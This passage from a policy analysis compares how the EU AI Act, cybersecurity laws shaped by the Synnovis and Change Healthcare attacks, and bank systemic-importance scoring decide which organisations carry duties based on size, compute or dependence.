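Hacker and colleagues' legal criticism concerns the definition of systemic risk more than the number 10²⁵. Because the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, it may exclude a danger that older models share. Their example is hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. If false information on a large scale is a danger, GPT-3.5 was worse, but it could fall outside the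 definition because it is less advanced. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge a counterargument, that people may act on an advanced model's rarer errors more often because they sound more convincing.

The comparison with the "most advanced" models also sets a standard that changes over time. A model may stop meeting it when better ones appear, even if just as many organisations still use the model in the same way. The fixed presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP limits this problem for now, since a model's past training compute never falls, but raising the threshold would bring the problem back.

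### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

Hacker and colleagues think that the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children and fundamental rights. These duties apply even if the platform is less advanced than its rivals. Unlike the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, the law doesn't require an effect on the EU market.

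Reach is a sensible measure for platforms, where harm spreads from user to user, but a poor one for the small embedded systems that Hacker and colleagues say a compute threshold misses. Company A has 40 customers, and Company C has 6,000. Company E has 15 million users, which would be well below the 45 million threshold even if its companion app counted as a platform.

When a platform adds AI to an existing service, an error can reach millions of people on the first day, a risk which user numbers capture and compute does not. The Omnibus therefore gives the threshold of 45 million users a limited role in the AI Act. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises developers of general-purpose models, now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms and search engines. The threshold determines who supervises these systems but doesn't make them high-risk.

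### How much Annex III already catches

Annex III addresses much of the complaint about small systems. Its entry on essential services covers software that prioritises the dispatch of emergency help, including medical aid. Company A would be covered even with 12 employees, a model trained on 3×10²⁴ FLOP and one hospital customer. It could hardly rely on an Article 6(3) exception, since its software directly affects who gets an ambulance first.

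The answer is incomplete, though. The draft guidelines exclude grid forecasting and cybersecurity software from the critical-infrastructure entry, along with anything used by an operator that hasn't been designated a critical entity. Tenant screening has no entry of its own. Company C's tool would be high-risk if it evaluated applicants' creditworthiness, which has an entry, but perhaps not if it only predicted whether they would be good neighbours.

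A deeper limitation is that the duties don't grow with dependence. Company A would face the same requirements whether 1, 40 or 400 hospitals used its software. Most are good requirements for a single hospital, but if the software failed at 400 hospitals on the same night, neighbouring hospitals couldn't take over each other's calls. Under the Act, Company A must test how accurate and robust its software is, but nobody has to find out how many hospitals in a region use it or whether they could all return to manual dispatch at once.

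The Act does connect a high-risk system to the model inside it, by requiring Company A and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical help that Company A needs. This rule also covers general-purpose models with open-source licences. But the developer of a freely downloadable model may never have heard of Company A and has little reason to negotiate with a 12-person firm.

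Annex III does not help with the opposite problem, a large model that few organisations use. The developer would have to rebut the compute presumption, which the Act allows only exceptionally. Whether this is over-inclusion depends on the danger in question. The model may pose little risk of halting hospitals, but, as supporters of the Californian threshold point out, someone could still misuse or steal it.

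### Keeping and revising the compute threshold

The Act's preamble presents training compute as an approximation of a model's capabilities, not a measure of harm. According to the European Commission, thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk, and could also account for how many users the model may affect. Developers know a model's training compute well before they know how many users it will have. A compute threshold is also harder to dispute than an assessment of "collective harm" or "complexity", for which Hacker and colleagues set no numerical cut-offs.

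Hacker and colleagues accept that a law may use compute, benchmarks, release dates or company size to limit who has duties. Such thresholds can spare small companies, make the law clearer and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of risk. They object that the Act makes the threshold part of the definition of systemic risk. Separating the threshold from the definition would let the EU keep compute as a first screen and still recognise that a smaller model can pose a systemic risk. But this would make little practical difference unless the Commission also designated such models or another law covered them.

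*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes a similar view, calling thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The EU can do this faster than California, where any change needs a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technical progress makes this necessary. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

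*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to using this power by April 2026. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, and observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. The Omnibus did not change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

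Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would match the American state laws and let the AI Office concentrate on fewer developers. But it would remove the presumption for a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, even if thousands of hospitals and banks used it. The Commission could keep that model covered by designating it under Annex XIII, which takes business users into account. To do so, it would have to show that the model, though older, still had an impact matching that of the most advanced models.

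## Cybersecurity law after the Synnovis and Change Healthcare attacks

Cybersecurity law deals with dependence on suppliers more directly than the AI Act does, because criminals can disrupt health care across a region or country by attacking one supplier. They did this in 2024 when they attacked Synnovis in London and Change Healthcare in the United States.

The two attacks show what happens to hospitals when a supplier they rely on stops working. A hospital without blood tests faces much the same problem whether ransomware or faulty software caused the outage. Neither attack involved a failure of AI, so the cases provide no evidence of how often AI systems fail.

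### The attack on Synnovis

Synnovis tests blood and tissue samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Claims Journal (2024) describes it as a partnership between the company Synlab UK and two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. On June 3, 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

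Emergency departments stayed open, but about four weeks after the Synnovis attack, pathology was still running at 54% of its earlier capacity, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024). Hospitals needed extra type O blood, which doctors can give when they don't know a patient's blood type. Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) reports that the two trusts postponed 111 cancer treatments in the second week, and that 46 organs went to other trusts.

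NHS England's weekly figures for the two trusts show how slowly services recovered.

| Week after the attack | Outpatient appointments postponed | Planned procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (June 10–16) | 1,294 | 320 |
| 4th (June 24–30) | 1,517 | 136 |
| 8th (July 22–28) | 1,074 | 52 |
| 11th (August 12–18) | 29 | 3 |
| 16th (September 16–22) | 6 | 5 |

By then the trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). The sharp fall in August came as Synnovis finished rebuilding its core IT systems. Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack* reports that Synnovis took back testing for family doctors in three boroughs on August 15, more than ten weeks after the attack.

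Postponing an appointment may cause a patient anything from no harm to serious harm. In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption from the Synnovis attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The Health Service Journal reported nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, including 170 in which patient care suffered. The true number may be higher, because staff had to notice and record each connection to the attack.

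Britain's main cybersecurity rules, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, date from 2018. They apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers, as a minister explained in the House of Lords debate published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The two trusts had duties as health care operators, including managing risks to their own services. Synnovis was the trusts' supplier, so it apparently had no direct duties under the regulations. It still had to keep patients' data secure under data protection law, which applies to organisations of any size that handle personal data.

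The trusts therefore had duties because of the function they performed, and Synnovis had duties because it handled data. Neither set of duties depended on headcount, and neither made a regulator responsible for checking that south-east London could still get blood tests if Synnovis stopped working.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers. HealthExec's *Feds make it official* calls it the largest medical claims processor in the United States. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said in March 2024 that the company processed 15 billion transactions a year and was involved in one in three patient records.

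Change Healthcare disconnected its systems after a ransomware attack on February 21, 2024. Many pharmacies could no longer check what a patient's insurance would cover, so some patients had to pay the full price or wait for their medicine. Hospitals could still treat patients but had trouble getting paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The association lobbies for hospitals and was seeking emergency payments for them at the time, but there is little doubt that the attack affected hospitals financially.

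Most of Change Healthcare's systems were working again by late April 2024, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. In June 2026, the academy's page *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) still listed financial, administrative and legal consequences for doctors' practices.

The attackers also stole data. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May 2024 that the breach would affect roughly a third of Americans, and a later official figure was 100 million. HIPAA Journal reports that the total reached 192.7 million in August 2025, which is well over half the population. This figure counts people whose data was exposed, not people whose care was delayed. The company took about 18 months to work out whose records it held, so a regulator that wanted to set duties by the number of people affected could not have got a reliable figure quickly.

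Before the attack, Change Healthcare already had security duties under HIPAA, whose privacy and security rules bind most health care providers, insurers, claims clearinghouses and their business associates (HHS, 2024). These duties depend on what an organisation does, although it may take its size into account when choosing safeguards. A size threshold would also have covered Change Healthcare, because its parent had revenue of about $372 billion in 2023.

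### Whether a duty would have prevented the attacks

Witty told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. HIPAA's security rule required Change Healthcare to verify who was using its systems but didn't name that method. At the end of 2024, HHS proposed making it compulsory in most cases. Change Healthcare was already subject to the law, so a different threshold would not have helped, but a more specific requirement or an inspector who tested the portal might have helped.

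The effect of a direct duty on Synnovis is harder to judge. The company already had a strong financial reason to protect itself, since the attack cost it £32.7 million according to its accounts, more than seven times its 2023 profit. Claims Journal carried a report headlined "London Hospitals Knew of Cyber Vulnerabilities Years Before Hack". A regulator with power over Synnovis could have ordered repairs, but it might have acted too late, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did with similar powers.

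Duties based on dependence could have done more to limit the damage after the attack. For example, a regulator could have required Synnovis and the trusts to arrange for other laboratories to take over the most urgent tests within a day, and to rehearse the switch. Some testing moved elsewhere in 2024, but the hospitals had to arrange much of it during the emergency.

Neither Synnovis nor Change Healthcare was small, so the attacks are weak evidence against size thresholds. The Synnovis case supports a narrower criticism, that a law can fail to cover a company because the company supplies the operator of an essential service instead of running the service itself. The argument that a 12-person supplier could cause similar disruption is sound, but it is based on how hospitals depend on suppliers, not on the 2024 attacks.

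### The EU's size rule and its exceptions

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, starts with a list of sectors and then applies a size threshold. Slaughter and May's *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation* counts 18 sectors, including food distribution and postal services. Within them, the directive generally covers organisations that are at least medium-sized, meaning they have 50 or more employees, or an annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million.

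The previous directive, from 2016, left each member state to identify its operators of essential services one by one. States did this so differently that a laboratory might have had duties in one country while an identical one across the border had none. According to the new directive's preamble, the EU chose a uniform size rule because of these differences. Two authorities are much less likely to disagree about a company's headcount than about whether its service is essential.

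The directive makes up for some of what size misses with two groups of exceptions. The first applies automatically to certain types of organisation, however small:

- providers of public communications networks and services;
- trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and similar proofs of identity;
- registries of top-level internet domains, and providers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numbers;
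- central government bodies, and regional ones if a risk assessment shows that disrupting their services could significantly affect critical activities;
- operators that a government has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Businesses that register domain names also have a few duties regardless of size.

The second group requires a judgement about the particular company. A small or micro company in a listed category comes under the directive if any of four conditions is met:

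- it is the only provider in a member state of a service that is essential for critical social or economic activities;
- disruption of its service could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health;
- disruption could create a significant systemic risk, especially where the effects could cross borders;
- it is critical because of its particular importance, nationally or regionally, to its sector or to other sectors that depend on it.

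These four conditions come close to criticality, dependency and substitutability, and the first condition is a simple test of substitutability. None of them sets a numerical threshold, and the wording leaves national authorities to decide what counts as "significant".

Every two years from April 2025, member states must tell the Commission how many organisations they have identified under each of the four conditions. No EU-wide total appears to be public. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for turning the directive into national law, so early figures would be weak evidence of how often they will eventually use the exceptions.

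The exceptions are also limited in a way that matters for AI, because they waive the size requirement but not the requirement to belong to a listed sector and type of organisation. Company A has too few employees and too little revenue for the general rule. If it delivers its ambulance software as a cloud service, it may count as a cloud provider, which is a listed type, and an authority could then bring it under the directive because a failure would endanger public health. If the hospitals run the same program on their own computers, Company A might not belong to any listed type, and no exception could apply. Like every organisation the directive covers, the hospitals would still have to manage the risk from their direct suppliers.

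Size also affects what the directive requires of the companies it covers. Their security measures must be proportionate to their size, their exposure to risk, and the likely severity of an incident. Authorities regularly inspect large companies in the most critical sectors, but usually check medium-sized ones only after seeing evidence of a problem.

### Naming individual suppliers in Britain

Britain left the EU before the bloc adopted NIS2 and is updating its own regulations with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, opened the House of Commons debate on the bill in January 2026 by citing the Synnovis attack of June 3, 2024, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

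The Bill would bring data centres and managed service providers (companies that run IT systems for other organisations) under the NIS Regulations, but it generally leaves out small and micro managed service providers. For electricity, it sets a threshold closer to a measure of possible harm, and a company with only a few programmers could meet it. A company that remotely controls at least 300 megawatts of demand, for example by switching car chargers on and off, would become an operator of an essential service, according to DAC Beachcroft.

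UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the text as introduced, also provides for the designation of "critical suppliers". Parliament is thus extending to health, energy and other sectors a kind of power that British regulators already have over technology suppliers to finance. The test has four parts:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulations cover.
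2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential or digital service that its customer provides.
4. The disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on the day-to-day functioning of society in all or part of the United Kingdom.

Designation has no minimum headcount or revenue, so a regulator could designate a company with 12 employees. The safeguards are mainly procedural. Before designating a supplier, the regulator must consult other relevant authorities, give the supplier its reasons and consider the supplier's response. The supplier can also appeal to a tribunal. These steps protect a small company from a careless decision, but they take time, and the regulator must first know that the company exists and who depends on it.

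Synnovis would very probably have met the test for designation as a critical supplier. It supplied two regulated trusts directly, its laboratories depended on IT systems, and the attack disrupted health care in part of the country for months. DAC Beachcroft notes that the government's explanatory notes use a pathology laboratory as their example of a critical supplier. But designation is optional, so the Bill would have protected patients in 2024 only if the health regulator had already chosen Synnovis from among the NHS's many suppliers and the resulting duties had addressed the weakness that the attackers used.

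The Bill leaves the detailed requirements for critical suppliers to later regulations, according to the Lords debate in Westminster Brief. This lets ministers adapt them to companies of different sizes, but a supplier can't yet estimate what designation would cost.

Another gap concerns indirect suppliers. If 30 small vendors used a model from Company D in their software, and together served every hospital in a region, Company D would not be supplying the hospitals directly. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Amendments*, to cover goods or services supplied "directly or through one or more intermediaries" where the operator "materially depends" on the supplier. This wording would fit AI supply chains better than the original text, though a regulator would need to map several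 layers of contracts to use it.

The Bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would require regulated organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would also have to warn customers likely to be affected, which would give a hospital a chance to switch to manual work before a fault spreads.

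### The American proposal to cover more than 300,000 organisations

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, requires companies to report cyber incidents but not to prevent them. A covered company would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress left it to CISA to define which companies must report.

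CISA's 2024 proposal would cover an organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it either exceeds the federal small-business size standard for its industry or meets a criterion for its sector. The size standards range from 100 to 1,500 employees in some industries and from about $2 million to $47 million in annual revenue in others. The sector criteria can cover organisations below those standards. For example, they include hospitals with at least 100 beds, small rural hospitals with "critical access" status, and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

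The sector criteria work like NIS2's exceptions but are much more definite. The manager of a water system can look up how many people it serves, whereas deciding what counts as "a significant impact on public health" requires an argument. However, the criteria don't cover a company that nobody thought to list. Company A, with $4 million in revenue, is below the size standard for software companies and would probably meet none of the sector criteria. Company B, the retailer with 80,000 staff, would probably be covered, because shops belong to the commercial facilities sector.

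CISA estimated that the rule would apply to more than 300,000 organisations, according to DWT's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). Companies and members of Congress objected that this was far broader than Congress had intended, and that companies would have to report too many kinds of incident in too much detail. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, also lists overlap with other reporting laws as a concern. A hospital chain might have to report the same attack to several authorities while its staff were still restoring its systems.

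The objection about numbers is partly valid, because CISA would have to sort through all these reports. But a report costs much less than a security programme, and only companies that have a serious incident must write one. Reports from ordinary companies can also help CISA warn critical ones about new methods of attack. Broad coverage therefore does less harm in a reporting law than in one that requires annual audits.

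In early 2026, CISA asked how to improve the proposal, including whether to change or drop the size test, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Dropping the test would exempt many companies whose failure would endanger nobody, but it could also exempt some very important ones. In 2024, CISA decided against separate criteria for health insurers, health IT companies and medical laboratories because the size test would cover enough of them. Without that test, a company like Change Healthcare or Synnovis might fall outside the rule unless CISA wrote a new criterion for it.

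CISA has not said publicly which option it chose. It missed its May 2026 target for the final rule, and Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that the government then aimed for September. The draft final rule had reached the White House budget office by early October, but its text was not public. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the draft was still awaiting review there on November 10.

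## How bank regulators score dependence, and the MetLife case

Europe's cybersecurity directive and the British Bill leave authorities to judge when a disruption would be "significant". For a similar purpose, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, gives the world's largest banks a numerical score for the damage their failure would do. The United States can also designate financial companies that are not banks, but it relies on judgement instead of a score. It designated four companies after the 2008 financial crisis, and none of them was still designated by the end of 2018.

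### How the score works

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories, each worth 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (roughly, everything the bank has lent, invested or committed) |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions; debts to them; securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Assets the bank holds in custody for clients; payments; underwriting of shares and bonds; trading volume |
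| Complexity | Derivatives traded outside exchanges; assets with no market price; securities for trading or sale |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |

For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000

A bank with 3% of the sample's exposures therefore scores 300 for size. A category score is the average of its indicators, except that custody and payments count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list, and any that national supervisors add. The overall score is:

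score = (size + interconnectedness + substitutability, up to 500 + complexity + cross-border activity) ÷ 5

A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* gives this surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier loans more weight. The banks in the last column come from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report on the list the Financial Stability Board published in November.

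| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JP Morgan |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including Citi and HSBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo |

The buckets soften the cliff effect. A bank that moves from bucket 1 to bucket 2 needs another half percentage point of capital and has 12 months to raise it. The largest step for banks now on the list is still at the bottom, where going from a score of 129 to 130 brings a 1% surcharge.

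Because scores are shares, inflation doesn't raise them, whereas it can push banks over fixed asset thresholds. But scores only measure banks relative to one another. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change, even though the whole system might have become more dangerous.

Supervisors can override the formula, including by adding a bank that scores below 130. The Committee expects such cases to be rare and wants verifiable evidence for them. Supervisors need a stronger justification to seek a lower surcharge for a bank from their own country than to seek a higher one, which makes it harder for governments to favour their own banks.

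Regulators can calculate these scores because large banks keep audited accounts and report the indicators under common definitions. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the sample totals and each bank's figures, so an outsider can recalculate the scores. No comparable data exist for AI suppliers.

### The cap on substitutability

The 500-point cap on the substitutability score can change a bank's surcharge. Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 150 for interconnectedness, 600 for substitutability, 100 for complexity and 150 for cross-border activity. Without the cap, its overall score is 1,200 ÷ 5 = 240, which puts it in bucket 2. The cap reduces 600 to 500, so the overall score becomes 1,100 ÷ 5 = 220, and the bank drops to bucket 1. If it has €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it can hold €2.5 billion less capital.

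The Committee decided on the cap in 2013, after finding that substitutability affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended. Without the cap, a bank with an average share of 20% in these businesses would score 2,000 in the category, which would add 400 points to its overall score. The cap limits that addition to 100 points, which puts the bank three buckets lower.

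The cap lowers the scores of the banks that clients would find hardest to replace, though there is a reasonable case for it because it stops one category from outweighing the other four. The Basel Committee planned to look for another way to measure substitutability at its next three-yearly review so that it could remove the cap. In 2021 it replaced these reviews with continuous monitoring (*G-SIB assessment methodology review process*, 2021), and the current formula still includes the cap.

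The substitutability cap mainly benefits American banks. *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that JP Morgan and Citi would both have been in higher buckets without the cap, and that JP Morgan had benefited for ten years in a row. The effect on the capital they hold is probably smaller, because US rules make the largest banks calculate a second score, which replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, and apply whichever surcharge is higher. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed updating that second method and adjusting it each year for growth and inflation.

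Even without a cap, the category would measure market share rather than the time or cost of switching. Market share is a fair proxy when a bank is so large that its rivals couldn't absorb its clients. It works badly for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank, whose clients had many alternatives but no time to switch.

Measuring banks against a worldwide total also understates local dependence. Silicon Valley Bank would have scored far below 130, because even a large share of Californian start-ups' payrolls is a tiny share of global payments. National authorities therefore assess separately which banks matter to their own economies. The Committee gives them principles for this but no formula. Similarly, Company A might handle half of the ambulance calls in one region but almost none of the world's, so its score would depend mostly on which total a regulator chose to divide by.

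### Shrinking at the end of the year

Most of the indicators measure a bank's position only on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days around that date, a practice regulators call window dressing.

A small reduction can be enough to lower a bank's surcharge. Suppose a bank is heading for a score of 232, just inside bucket 2, and holds 3% of the sample's derivatives, which gives it a score of 300 on that indicator. The indicator is a third of one category and therefore a fifteenth of the overall score. If the bank cuts its derivatives by 15% in late December, the indicator falls to about 255 and the overall score to 229, which is in bucket 1. The surcharge falls from 1.5% to 1.0%, and the bank can rebuild its position in January.

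The Committee wants banks to respond to the score, so it publishes the bucket thresholds and sample totals to show them how their decisions affect the surcharge. Selling off a complex derivatives business makes a bank's failure less damaging only if the bank leaves that business permanently, rather than for a week. When several large banks withdraw from a market at the same time, their clients may struggle to trade.

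In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed a remedy and cited a working paper by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, *The G-SIB framework incentivises window-dressing behaviour*. The researchers used data from a quantitative impact study, in which banks supply figures so that regulators can estimate the effect of a rule. They had to separate the effect of the scoring system from other year-end changes, since many markets are quiet in late December anyway. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives, and says that window dressing accounted for around half of the contractions the researchers observed.

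Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Committee that its proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. They had a reason to object, since their members include banks that would face higher surcharges. They have a point about the size of the effect, because any estimate depends on what banks would have done in December without the surcharge. The existence of the incentive is harder to doubt, because the worked example follows directly from the published formula.

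The Committee's remedy is to replace most year-end values with an average over the year. How well this works depends on how often banks measure them. Suppose a bank holds €10 trillion in derivatives but cuts them to €8.5 trillion for the last five days of the year.

| Method | Amount that counts towards the score |
|---|---|
| Year-end value | €8.5 trillion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €9.63 trillion |
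| Average of 365 daily values | €9.98 trillion |

With quarterly readings, the bank could also shrink in March, June and September and get back to €8.5 trillion. With a daily average, it could lower the figure much only by holding fewer derivatives for most of the year. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"* reports that the Committee favoured daily averages in 2024 but asked for views on averages of less frequent readings, which cost banks less to produce.

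On October 16, 2026, more than a decade after the first scores, the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing and opened a consultation on the wider method. Every bank with exposures above €200 billion must currently publish its indicators. Walker (2026) calculates in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising this threshold to €350 billion could relieve 24 banks of that requirement.

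AI developers could manipulate their user counts in the same way. If the Commission counted a model's registered business users on a fixed date to apply the AI Act's figure of 10,000, a developer could close dormant accounts the week before to get below it.

### The American power over non-banks

The Basel score covers only banks, but one of the most expensive rescues of the 2008 crisis was of AIG, an insurance group. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and its members include the heads of the main financial regulators.

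The Council can designate a non-bank financial company if "material financial distress" at the company, or the nature of its business, could threaten US financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's. The Fed then supervises the company, which faces stricter reporting and stress tests (Business Insurance, 2016).

The Act gives the Council a list of factors but no formula for combining them. In 2012 the Council published guidance that narrowed its discretion. The Council would first screen for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also passed one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It would then examine size, interconnectedness and substitutability to judge how much damage a company's failure could do, and leverage, liquidity and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress.

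| Company | Designated | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | The Council withdrew it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric | July 2013 | The Council withdrew it in June 2016 |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | The Council withdrew it in October 2018 |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | A court rescinded it in March 2016 |

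GE Capital's case shows that designation can help make a company less dangerous to the financial system. After its designation, the company sold much of its lending business, cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term borrowing, and the Council then released it. These were lasting changes, not temporary year-end reductions. General Electric also had business reasons to leave finance, so designation doesn't explain the whole change.

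### Why the court sided with MetLife

MetLife, the largest US life insurer, sued in January 2015. Courthouse News reported that MetLife accused the Council of "unsupported guesswork", of fixating on its size, and of applying standards meant for banks. None of the other designated companies went to court.

Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation on March 30, 2016, and the court unsealed her reasons a week later. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of financial company the Council could designate, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016). She objected instead to how the Council had reached its decision.

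Collyer's first objection concerned vulnerability. The Council had assumed that MetLife was already in distress and considered what would happen next, without analysing how likely that distress was, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports. This method is respectable, and the Basel Committee uses it openly, scoring banks on the impact of their failure and ignoring the probability. But the Council had told companies in 2012 that it would look at vulnerability too, and Collyer found that it had changed its policy without acknowledging or explaining the change.

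The judge's second objection was that the Council had not explained how the damage would occur. *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016) notes that the Council's guidance also defined a "threat to the financial stability of the United States" as harm to financial markets severe enough to damage the wider economy significantly. Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* quotes the finding that the Council asserted such damage "but never explained how it would result".

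Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer reasoned that a regulator can't tell whether a measure does more harm than good without knowing its cost. Dechert's *MetLife opinion turns the tables on FSOC* concluded that the Council would in future need rigorous, empirical analysis of how a company's distress would spread. That standard would suit the US Chamber of Commerce, which Dechert's lawyers had represented in support of MetLife.

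The ruling therefore didn't establish that MetLife was safe, or that regulators can't assess dependence on an insurer. The Council might have won on the first two points if it had followed its guidance or openly changed it first. No higher court decided the question. The government appealed but settled in January 2018, under a new president, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

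### How the power fell out of use

By then the Council had released AIG, which had shrunk considerably since the crisis. It released Prudential that October. Unlike GE Capital, Prudential had not sold off its main businesses, so its release had more to do with how the Council interpreted the evidence than with changes in the company.

In December 2019 the Council rewrote its guidance. It would first ask existing regulators to deal with risky activities across a whole market, and would consider designating a single company only if that failed. In line with Collyer's objections, it would also estimate how likely the company was to get into distress, and would designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs.

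In November 2023, under the next administration, the Council dropped all three conditions. It has not designated any new non-bank under either version of the guidance, so nobody knows how a court would treat a designation under the looser 2023 version. A future Council can rewrite the guidance again without a change in the law.

### Was the designation arbitrary, or did the country lose a tool it needed?

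The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* argues that the Council substituted conclusions for reasoning, dismissed contrary evidence and ignored the history of the insurance business. The point about insurance has some force. A life insurer's customers generally can't withdraw their money overnight, and many would lose part of it if they cancelled their policies, so a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank is less likely. The Council's independent insurance expert voted against designating MetLife. A company in MetLife's position also had no score to check or dispute, and no published threshold it could get below by changing its business.

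Defenders of the power reply that requiring the Council to show that distress is probable would defeat the power's purpose. AIG looked strong until shortly before it needed rescuing. Under such a test the Council would usually act too late, and its announcement might frighten away the company's lenders and bring on the failure. Defenders also argue that a strict cost-benefit test is biased against using the power, because a company can itemise its compliance costs, whereas the benefit is preventing a crisis that may never happen anyway.

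Both sides seem partly right. The Council's reasoning about MetLife was poor by its own standards, and a better written decision could have fixed much of that. The reply about timing is also sound, and it applies beyond insurers. Hospitals needed a plan for losing Synnovis whether or not anyone could have predicted the ransomware attack. But the court ended only one of the four designations. The Council ended the other three itself, two of them after a change of government, and even a perfectly reasoned decision would not have prevented that.

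A formula is harder to abandon quietly, because other countries use it too and anyone can see when a bank's surcharge no longer matches its published score. It still contains political choices, such as the cap on substitutability. The Committee's standards also have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

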